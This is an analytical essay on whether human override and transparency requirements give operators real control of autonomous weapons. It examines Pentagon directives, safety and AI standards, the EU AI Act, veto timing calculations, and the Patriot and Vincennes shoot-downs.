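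It isn't clear that anyone checks whether the technology is explainable. Before forces may field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, reviewers must verify a list of points, including the feedback on status and the training in the system's limits, but the list has no separate item for explainable technology. The subject would come up only when reviewers check that the weapon's AI is consistent with the principles, which require it to be traceable, not explainable.

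American policy therefore supports part of the argument for transparency. Under it, operators must know a system's status and tested limits, and somebody must be able to inspect its design records. At most, specialists might have to explain the reasoning behind a single output, depending on what is "appropriate".

### Weapons that escape senior review

Senior approval is the directive's main safeguard for weapons that no operator supervises. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

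Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, to equipment.

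The air-defence battery falls in the second group. Weapons in the two supervised groups may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets, so a gun that picked out individual soldiers near a base would need senior review. An attacking aircraft with a pilot inside would probably still count as equipment.

The Department has clear reasons to exempt supervised defences, which are old, face attacks that leave no time for approvals, and mostly shoot at missiles and drones. But it also exempts them partly because they have an override, which the operator may have only seconds to use. The exemption depends on how the weapon is designed and how commanders intend to use it. The directive doesn't require evidence that operators in this role catch a useful share of the system's mistakes.

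An exempt weapon must still meet the rules on testing, interfaces and legal review. Officials must also record why they think it is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. If commanders moved the battery from its desert range to the edge of a civilian airport, the service that owns it would have to consider whether the new surroundings called for more tests. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require both reviews to be repeated.

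In cases of urgent military need, any one of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. Breaking Defense notes that the old and new versions of the policy both allow this for most aspects of the review. As worded, the waiver covers the review and approval process but not the design rules in paragraph 1.2.a. A weapon that received a waiver would still need an understandable interface with feedback on its status, but the senior officials would not have verified that it had one.

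Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the Department had yet triggered the full review process. After it, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes similar reticence. Secrecy about particular weapons is normal, but it prevents legislators and the public from checking what effect the rules have.

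The remaining checks on exempt weapons are now moving faster. On 28 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, many of which are probably exempt as supervised defences. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That is sensible if bases are much alike, but people will differ on whether an airport next door counts as a "material change". The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

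### What changed after 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained the standard of appropriate human judgment and the same basic classes of weapon, though several details differed. Officials made only administrative changes to it in 2017.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training achieve | They "ensure" the weapon performs | They give "sufficient confidence" |
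| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to its limits | Terminate, or "seek" operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input |
| Feedback on status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Explainable technology | No clause | "Appropriate", for "relevant personnel" |
| Lost link on an unmanned platform (semi-autonomous weapons) | No new targets | No clause |
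| Waiver for urgent need | Can't remove legal review | No such exception |

The revision expanded what people should be able to know about a weapon by adding the clause on transparent, auditable and explainable technology and making the AI principles part of the policy. The change from "traceable" to "transparent" feedback may also be significant. Traceable feedback could be a log that an investigator reads afterwards, while transparent feedback suggests something an operator can understand at the time. Neither version defines the words, so this is a guess about what the drafters meant.

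The changes strengthen human control in two ways and weaken it in one. A weapon that must *obtain* an answer can't go ahead if it gets no reply, whereas one that only had to *seek* an answer perhaps could. The limits now cover area as well as time. But the changes also removed the rule about broken links, the only clause that dealt directly with the jammed drone. The new wording on limits only partly replaces it, because a drone can lose its link while still within its permitted time and area.

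The 2023 directive still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, although its waiver provision no longer expressly excludes them, as the 2012 version did. The requirement is in a separate clause that the waiver provision doesn't mention. The Deputy Secretary could therefore probably waive the senior officials' check that a legal review had taken place, but not the review itself.

### NATO and Britain

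America's allies have similar principles, worded slightly differently. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, lists three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including the American standard of human judgment.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. Under the principle of "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, through means such as review methods, sources and procedures. Good documentation could satisfy much of this, although the title sounds stronger than the American "traceable". NATO's principle of governability closely follows the American one, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

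Britain's Ministry of Defence set out five principles for military AI in 2022. The "understanding" principle requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. Because it covers outputs, it comes closer than the American principle to addressing the reasons behind a particular result. But the ministry wrote that absolute transparency about the workings of every system was neither desirable nor practicable. It also asked for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, with no separate principle on switching systems off. The ministry's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, turns the principles into instructions for the teams that develop and use military AI.

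All three sets of principles rely on the word "appropriate" or a similar word. This lets one text cover both a logistics program and a missile, but two allies could apply nearly identical wording and reach different decisions about the same drone.

### A new targeting doctrine and an overdue directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon neither released it nor announced the change. Bloomberg News journalists reviewed the text and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as one "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move towards systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require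 completely autonomous systems.

A chapter about the future doesn't authorise any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still governs approvals. But the change it describes would make override much more important. Someone who monitors attacks but doesn't start them must notice a problem, decide that it is serious and act in time, and she depends much more on what the screen shows her. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg News found that it contains none. In reply, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

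*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version had been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest one available to outsiders. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, it has gone ahead with the organisations that will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan for a new command for uncrewed forces to reach an initial level of operation by 1 October 2027.

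Under the memorandum, the new directive must be consistent with a policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to take corrective action when necessary. This requires some transparency, since nobody can monitor what they can't observe. But they only have to observe how the system operates and what results, not how it arrived at its decisions. The definition also doesn't specify who does the monitoring or whether the correction has to come before the damage. If an investigator studied a mistaken strike and had the software changed a week later, that might count as corrective action.

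The memorandum doesn't use the words "transparent" or "explainable". The update's drafters could therefore drop the 2023 clause on explainable technology without contradicting the president's instructions, though they may keep it. The memorandum also doesn't require them to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does state that commanders remain responsible and accountable for lawful use, and it calls for rigorous testing.

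It also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual review could help the rules keep up with software that changes every few months, but it could also make them less stable for engineers, who may need years to design an interface around them.

An update could settle whether the directive applies to software that recommends targets but never fires at them. The 2023 text excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security makes a related point about "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for AI programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It isn't clear where such programs fit in the directive's classes.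 If they fall outside it, an operator's screen could show exactly what an interceptor was about to do but not why a program had recommended launching it, because the directive's interface rules wouldn't apply to that program. The AI principles would still apply, because they cover the Department's AI in general.

### Who else may switch the system off?

Besides operators and commanders, a company that supplies a weapon's software may be able to stop the weapon by limiting, changing or withdrawing the software. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Department to adopt a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous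 Weapons Rules*, writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

Anthropic's refusal is a restriction on use, which keeps a model out of a weapon, whereas an override stops a weapon that is already active. The two can overlap in practice, because a company that can enforce its restrictions remotely might also be able to shut down a deployed system.

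The June memorandum addresses both override and transparency. It instructs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The quoted words could apply to the whole list, which would let a supplier disable a system if the government agrees, or only to modifications, in which case a supplier must never be able to disable one.

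The memorandum also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern, which a company that only negotiates for a restriction may not have shown.

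There is a good case for keeping this power from suppliers. A company should not be able to switch off a battery while its crew is under missile attack, and the company's managers do not answer to the chain of command for the consequences. But the supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, perhaps from another customer. Under the stricter reading, it could only warn the government, and a weapon might keep operating while officials considered the warning.

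The clause also supports transparency by requiring that the government know of every material change to a model. If a supplier could change a model without telling anyone, the crew's knowledge of its tested limits would go out of date without their noticing. With the requirement, at least someone in government knows that new tests are due, which fits the 2023 directive's rule that changes to a system require new testing. The memorandum doesn't require suppliers to hand over their training data or design records, although military personnel would seem to need some of these to meet the "traceable" principle when the model is commercial.

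### A Senate bill with a general override

Congress may go further than the Pentagon has. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports that the committee largely welcomed such weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also tried to make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Under the draft, systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and provide adequate monitoring data to the people who control them.

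If these requirements cover every autonomous weapon, all of them would need an override, which would no longer be the defining feature of one class. A drone designed to hunt radars beyond radio range would then be hard to approve, unless a preset abort counted as a method of termination.

The bill would also require records of "target selection data and logic", which comes closer than anything in the directive to requiring the reasoning behind a particular decision. These records would mainly help investigators, since operators would get the monitoring data. A separate repository would collect records of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that later commanders could learn where a weapon tends to go wrong.

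The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. In its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. Without testers, the clauses on realistic conditions would be hard to enforce.

The House committee's version, according to Liang, tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves it more discretion. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the Senate had not taken up its own bill since a procedural vote failed in July, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start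 again. Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill on which the Senate's framework is largely based, is in line to chair the committee that would write the Senate's next version.

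## How do engineering standards specify an override?

The Senate's draft would require some means of intervening in an attack or ending it, but a contractor couldn't build or test a weapon without also knowing who or what intervenes, what the intervention stops and how quickly it has to work. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied how American officials had turned the Pentagon's 2012 directive into more detailed rules. They distinguish "control-by-design", which people exercise in advance through testing, legal review and the weapon's built-in behaviour, from a "finger on the button", the power to stop an attack already under way. They found established procedures for control-by-design, though they doubted that existing tests were adequate for software that learns. They found no specific guidance on how an operator should use the power to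 stop an attack.

Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons that choose their own targets after a person has set the initial parameters. Nobody can stop the first weapon after that. An operator can veto the second weapon's attacks, but only within a very short time. They ask whether a human controls the second weapon, and under what conditions the operator could actually use the veto. Safety engineers have a partial answer, which depends on time.

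### Time to detect and intervene

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the safety standard that Directive 3000.09 names. It applies when a contract requires it. The latest version is the 2012 edition with one amendment, Change 1, which the Pentagon issued in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. In a presentation titled *MIL-STD-882E*, two Pentagon safety officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if a standards council approved it. Guidance from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still cites 882E with Change 1.

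The standard assigns each software function to one of five "software control categories". *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this way of judging software's contribution to risk as unique to 882E. In category 1, "autonomous", the software controls dangerous hardware, and neither a person nor a device can safely detect an error and intervene before a mishap. In category 2, "semi-autonomous", there is time to do so. In category 3, the software issues a command that something else has to complete, and there are independent backups. Category 4 software supplies safety-related information to an operator, who doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap. Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

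"Autonomous" therefore depends here on the time available, whereas in the directive it depends on who selects the target. The air-defence battery's launch function would probably be in category 2 if the operator has time to catch a mistake and in category 1 if she doesn't. The munition that has lost its link would be in category 1 unless it carried an independent device that could detect the error and stop the dive.

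A category 2 rating doesn't prove that a weapon has a human override, because "independent safety mechanisms" can intervene instead of a person. The standard also refers to "predetermined" intervention, meaning somebody has worked out the correct response beforehand. This suits a plant operator who closes a valve when a warning light comes on. The battery's operator has to decide whether the warning is right, and the standard contains no criteria for that decision.

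The wording on time also seems to contain a slip. Category 2 includes displays that require an operator to take immediate action, and a note assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator never has time to spare. The drafters probably meant the reverse, since they put the remark after a "but", as a reassurance. An assessor who followed the literal text could rate a display as semi-autonomous even if it leaves the operator too little time.

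The standard also covers only mishaps, which it defines mainly as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Shooting down an airliner that the software mistook for a missile would count, but a munition diving on a surrendering crew might not, because it would be working as designed.

### How category and severity set the rigour

The standard rules out estimating software's failure rate from past data, as engineers often can for a valve from the record of similar valves, on the grounds that each program is specific to its application. Instead, it sets how thoroughly engineers must check the software, based on its control category and the severity of the worst mishap it could contribute to. A mishap that causes a single death is "catastrophic", the highest of four levels. "Critical" mishaps include permanent partial disability and injuries that put at least three people in hospital.

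The combination gives an index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

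For most weapons, the relevant column is the catastrophic one, where categories 1 and 2 have the same index. Giving the battery's operator enough time to veto a launch therefore doesn't reduce the checking that its software needs. To reach index 2, the designers would have to add independent backups and require something besides the software, such as a person, to complete each launch command. Time to intervene lowers the index only in the critical column, which seems prudent because an operator who has time to catch a mistake may still miss it.

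Index 1 also gives engineers a good deal of transparency, because they can't analyse the code unless the supplier shares it. But reading the code may reveal little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further to deal with autonomous systems and AI.

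The standard also does not forbid a weapon whose software falls short of the requirements. If a programme leaves out some of the index 1 work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The weapon might then enter service without the missing work, though an investigator could later find out who had accepted the risk.

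For any hazard, the standard ranks five kinds of safeguard from most to least effective:

1. design the hazard out;
2. change the design to make a mishap rarer or less severe;
3. add engineered features or devices that interrupt it;
4. add warnings;
5. rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A stop button is a device, but it partly depends on the two weakest kinds of safeguard, because a warning must reach the operator and her training must have prepared her to respond. A cut-out that prevents the battery from firing into an airliner's corridor does not depend on them to work. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth kind alone. An engineer who followed this ranking would add an operator's veto to other safeguards but would be reluctant to depend on it.

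### Controllability and levels of transparency

Two civilian standards bodies have dealt more directly with control and transparency. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. To be controllable, a system must represent its state to the controller well enough for her to control it, and it must accept and execute her instructions.

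The first condition requires transparency about the system's status, but not about its reasoning. ISO/IEC add that controllability can be important where the underlying techniques can't provide full explainability. This conflicts with Liu and Xu's claim that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how a system makes its decisions. On the engineers' definition, the battery is controllable if its screen shows that it is about to launch at a given track and the stop button works, even if nobody can explain why the system gave the track its label. The operator may still need that explanation to decide whether to stop the launch, which the definition doesn't cover.

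The jammed munition is in what the specification calls an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which a system can't receive or execute feasible instructions. The specification lists interrupted communications as one cause. The munition is out of control in this sense even if it is flying perfectly and heading for a legitimate target. The opposite is a "safe state", which has no unwanted consequences and leads to none. This is hard to provide in a weapon that is already in the air because, while a factory robot can usually stop, a munition has to come down somewhere with its explosive.

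TS 8200 also separates taking control from using it. In a "transfer of control", one controller releases the relevant switches or functions and another takes them over, and neither step changes what the system does. Transfers take time, and both sides may be uncertain during them. If the battery's operator had to take over from an automatic mode before she could cancel a launch, she would need time to do both. As in 882E, the controller needn't be human.

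The electrical engineers' association IEEE published its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five measurable levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A buyer can use the levels to write requirements for a new system or to assess an existing one.

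This is useful for weapons, because a buyer could demand a high level for investigators and a modest one for users with only seconds to read. Specifying levels would also give testers something to check in place of a vague word like "transparent". The bystander category is harder to apply, since an army is unlikely to want to explain its munitions to everyone in their path. The standard covers autonomous systems in general, but the examples in IEEE (2022) are civilian, such as automated cars, care robots and systems that recommend medical diagnoses.

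No military buyer is publicly known to require TS 8200 or IEEE 7001, though armed forces don't avoid civilian standards bodies altogether. For instance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Application of systems engineering on defence programs* (2026) sets requirements specifically for defence agencies' projects, including the Pentagon's. The joint group that reviews 882E is also instructed to consider non-government standards, and could recommend replacing 882E with one. But those instructions concern standards for system safety as a whole, so the group might never consider a specialised one on transparency.

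### What Europe requires of civilian systems

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a more explicit rule on override. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

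Article 14 is stricter than 882E and TS 8200 in requiring a human overseer. It also combines the power to stop a system with some of the knowledge needed to use that power well. Yet it sets no minimum time for intervention, so a provider would still have to work out whether the overseer can stop the system in time.

None of this binds a weapon's maker, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so a company that sold the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force could face the Act's duties only for the police version. European governments can copy Article 14 into their weapons contracts, but the Act doesn't require them to.

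### Five ways to stop an attack

A requirement that a weapon "have an override" is incomplete until it specifies which kind. The five main kinds stop different things:

| Form | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Veto before firing | Cancels a launch that the system has announced | Useless once the weapon has fired |
| Abort in flight | Diverts, disarms or destroys a munition on its way to the target | Needs a working link and enough distance from the target |
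| Deactivation | Switches off a function, so that no new attacks begin | May not affect munitions already launched |
| Recall | Brings an unused munition back or sends it to a holding area | Needs a link, and enough fuel or battery to return |
| Preset limits | End the attack when a time, area or other limit is reached | Cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw |

A contract that required only deactivation could therefore be met by a battery whose operator has no way to stop an interceptor in flight.

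Preset limits aren't strictly an override, though Firlej and Taeihagh classify the 2012 directive's rule on ending engagements that run too long under the "finger on the button". Such limits can also cover a lost link. For example, an engineer might programme the munition to abort if it stops receiving a signal from its operator every few seconds.

The engineer would then have to choose how long the munition should wait for the link to return before aborting. At 30 metres per second, a wait of 60 seconds lets it fly another 1.8 kilometres with nobody able to intervene. An immediate abort avoids this, but it would let an enemy with a jammer disarm every munition in range. That risk may tempt commanders to choose long waits or to switch the abort feature off.

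### The time condition

For the forms in which a person acts during the attack, the window for intervention has to be longer than the time the intervention takes. The operator has to notice that something needs her attention, understand what is happening and decide what to do. The system then has to transmit and carry out her command. For a veto on an object that flies straight towards the battery at a constant speed, the condition is:

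**(range at announcement − range at firing) ÷ speed > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit**

Suppose the battery announces a target when it is 18 kilometres away and fires when it is 6 kilometres away. The target covers the 12 kilometres in between in 40 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 13.3 seconds at 900 metres per second. Suppose also that the operator needs 4 seconds to notice the announcement, 9 to understand it and 7 to decide, and that her command takes 1 second to reach the launcher. The total is 21 seconds, so she can veto the launch against the slower target but not the faster one.

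Reading an explanation of why the software labelled the object a missile would take her another 8 seconds. She would then need 29 seconds in total, unless reading it shortened one of the other steps.

| | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Window for a veto | 40 s | 13.3 s |
| Without the explanation (21 s) | 19 s to spare | 7.7 s too late |
| With the explanation (29 s) | 11 s to spare | 15.7 s too late |

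The explanation doesn't change whether she can act in either case, but it does at some speeds in between. She can veto launches against objects slower than about 571 metres per second without the explanation, but only those slower than about 414 with it. The designers could compensate by having the battery announce targets earlier. To give her a veto at 900 metres per second, it would have to announce them when they are more than 24.9 kilometres away, or 32.1 with the explanation. Letting the object come closer before firing would also give her more time, but would put the airbase at greater risk if the object is a missile.

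Airliners are slow by these standards. One approaching at 250 metres per second would leave a window of 48 seconds, so a veto is most feasible against one of the mistakes people fear most, shooting down an airliner. But this holds only while the operator has nothing else to do. If two objects appear together at 300 metres per second, the window is 40 seconds. Dealing with them one after the other takes her 42 seconds, so she is 2 seconds too late for the second.

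The 21-second figure also leaves out a lot of variation. If it is the median for trained crews, half of their attempts take longer. A usable requirement would therefore specify the conditions and an acceptable rate of failure. For example, it might require operators to stop the launch in at least 95 of 100 trials when the software mislabels an object approaching at up to 400 metres per second and they don't know that a mistake is coming. A tester could check that requirement, unlike one for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

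Engineers would also have to agree on how to run such trials. *Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), proposes a standard for testing people and AI together, with actual users in realistic conditions. Such trials could also show whether the 8 seconds spent reading an explanation delay the operator overall. A good explanation might help her understand the situation faster and save as much time as it takes to read, while a poor one might raise new doubts and slow her down further.

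If the drawback is real, the designers could show the explanation on the screen only when the window is longer than 29 seconds. For objects travelling at roughly 414 to 571 metres per second, the operator would then have a veto but no explanation.

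## Does the power to override amount to control?

An operator with a working stop button and enough time to press it can veto an attack. But if control means that her judgment affects what the weapon attacks, she may still not have control. Defenders of human override expect it to serve three purposes, and a veto that serves one can fail to serve the others.

### What the human is there to do

The operator's most obvious job is to be a fail-safe, catching mistakes that the engineered safeguards miss, especially those that no person would make. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into labelling school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than soldiers do on average but still make some that a soldier would have noticed at once.

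Defenders of override also want somebody to be accountable. Otherwise everyone involved in a mistaken attack might escape blame by saying that they couldn't have foreseen it, as Kwik and van Engers feared with opaque software. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this problem is manageable if a commander sends the weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible, and takes the blame if she sends it elsewhere. But the commander would have to know that the battlefield resembles the one she expected, and she often can't know this in a crowded place that changes quickly.

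The remaining job is to decide, as a moral agent, whether to kill. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that when a weapon picks a human target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die, which is profoundly disrespectful. Burri answers that such a machine is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her comparison leaves out the people who sent the machine, who are more like someone who releases a lion into a crowd, and few would excuse that person.

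These jobs have different requirements. An operator acting as a fail-safe needs time and some information that the software lacks or has misread. Accountability may require only that the operator knew what she was doing when she switched the system on. Moral agency seems to require an actual decision about the target. An operator who lets a launch go ahead because she was looking at another track hasn't made that decision, even though her veto worked throughout.

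One proposal for meeting all three demands starts from five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. a person selects the target and starts the attack;
2. software suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
3. software selects a target and a person must approve it;
4. software selects and attacks, and a person can veto;
5. software selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

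Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A veto alone would be acceptable only for defences against equipment, such as incoming missiles. Approval would be enough for targets that planners had already chosen, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. An ability to loiter, learn or swarm would be a reason for more control. The operator of the air-defence battery could therefore keep only a veto, but a person would have to choose the loitering munition's target. Even under a theory built around the value of human intervention, a power to override is enough for only a narrow class of weapons.

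### Two accidents with people at the controls

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a summary of the British inquiry, records that the battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw what looked like a missile coming for them, got no friendly reply from the aircraft's identification system, and had about a minute to decide. They could have held their fire, and the board of inquiry thought the system would then probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

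Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the jet while following its self-defence rules, but that no single cause was to blame. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes him on two contributing factors, the failed identification system and the "wide classification criteria" by which the Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*, an unofficial listing, adds the rules of engagement and the Patriot's firing doctrine.

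A minute is nearly three times the 21 seconds that the imagined battery's operator needed for a veto, so time alone doesn't explain what happened. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they had little they could use to contradict it. Someone who knew how wide the criteria were might have doubted the label, but a stop button doesn't provide that knowledge of the weapon's limits.

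Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports two more such incidents that spring. A Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot, and another American jet bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and found, according to SpaceNews, that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. A greater role for operators might have changed little if they still had only the Patriot's own radar data. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody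 had fixed it.

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had made a different kind of mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The large screens in front of him didn't show altitude, so crew members had to read it from small displays and work out the trend themselves. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part.

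The captain of the Vincennes had to give the order to fire, so he had more control than any override provides, and far more time than most allow. But he didn't have an accurate picture of the situation. Trusting the computer would probably have saved the airliner in 1988, while distrusting it would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003. General advice to trust computers more, or to trust them less, would therefore have prevented only one of the two disasters.

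The accidents are good evidence that a person can have the authority and the time to prevent a mistaken attack and still not prevent it, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Governments hold inquiries after disasters but rarely when an operator cancels a launch and an airliner lands safely, so nobody can calculate from such cases what share of mistakes operators catch. The cases also don't show that removing the operator would help. The Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, and a rule that made crews hesitate longer might have let some of those through.

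### How the screen shapes the decision

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, thinks the Patriot crew's trust reflects a deeper problem than poor training. She objects to the idea that a weapon is a neutral tool with no influence on its user's decision. Software selects and orders what operators see and suggests what to do next, so it influences their judgment before they decide. For example, the US Army's ATLAS project, which puts target recognition into ground vehicles, gives the gunner a ready-made list of "objects of interest" to choose from.

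Schwarz describes three limits on the operator. The cognitive limit is that people tend to decide quickly and automatically once a computer has offered an answer, which leads to automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments. People also tend to attribute intentions and expertise to a machine whose workings they can't see, much as they infer what another person is thinking. The epistemic limit is that the operator often can't tell what the software's suggestion is based on. Schwarz argues that an operator probably knows something of a commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and so has some idea when to object to a target the commander proposes, but may know nothing comparable about the data behind a target that software proposes. The temporal limit is partly a shortage of seconds, but Schwarz adds that a system built to predict and recommend itself pushes the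 operator to act, when the morally right response may be to wait.

Small choices in how a display presents information can unintentionally influence an operator's decision. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that an operator might respond differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent probability that it is not, although the two are equivalent. If the wording can change whether a strike goes ahead, whoever wrote it has some of the control that the operator appears to have.

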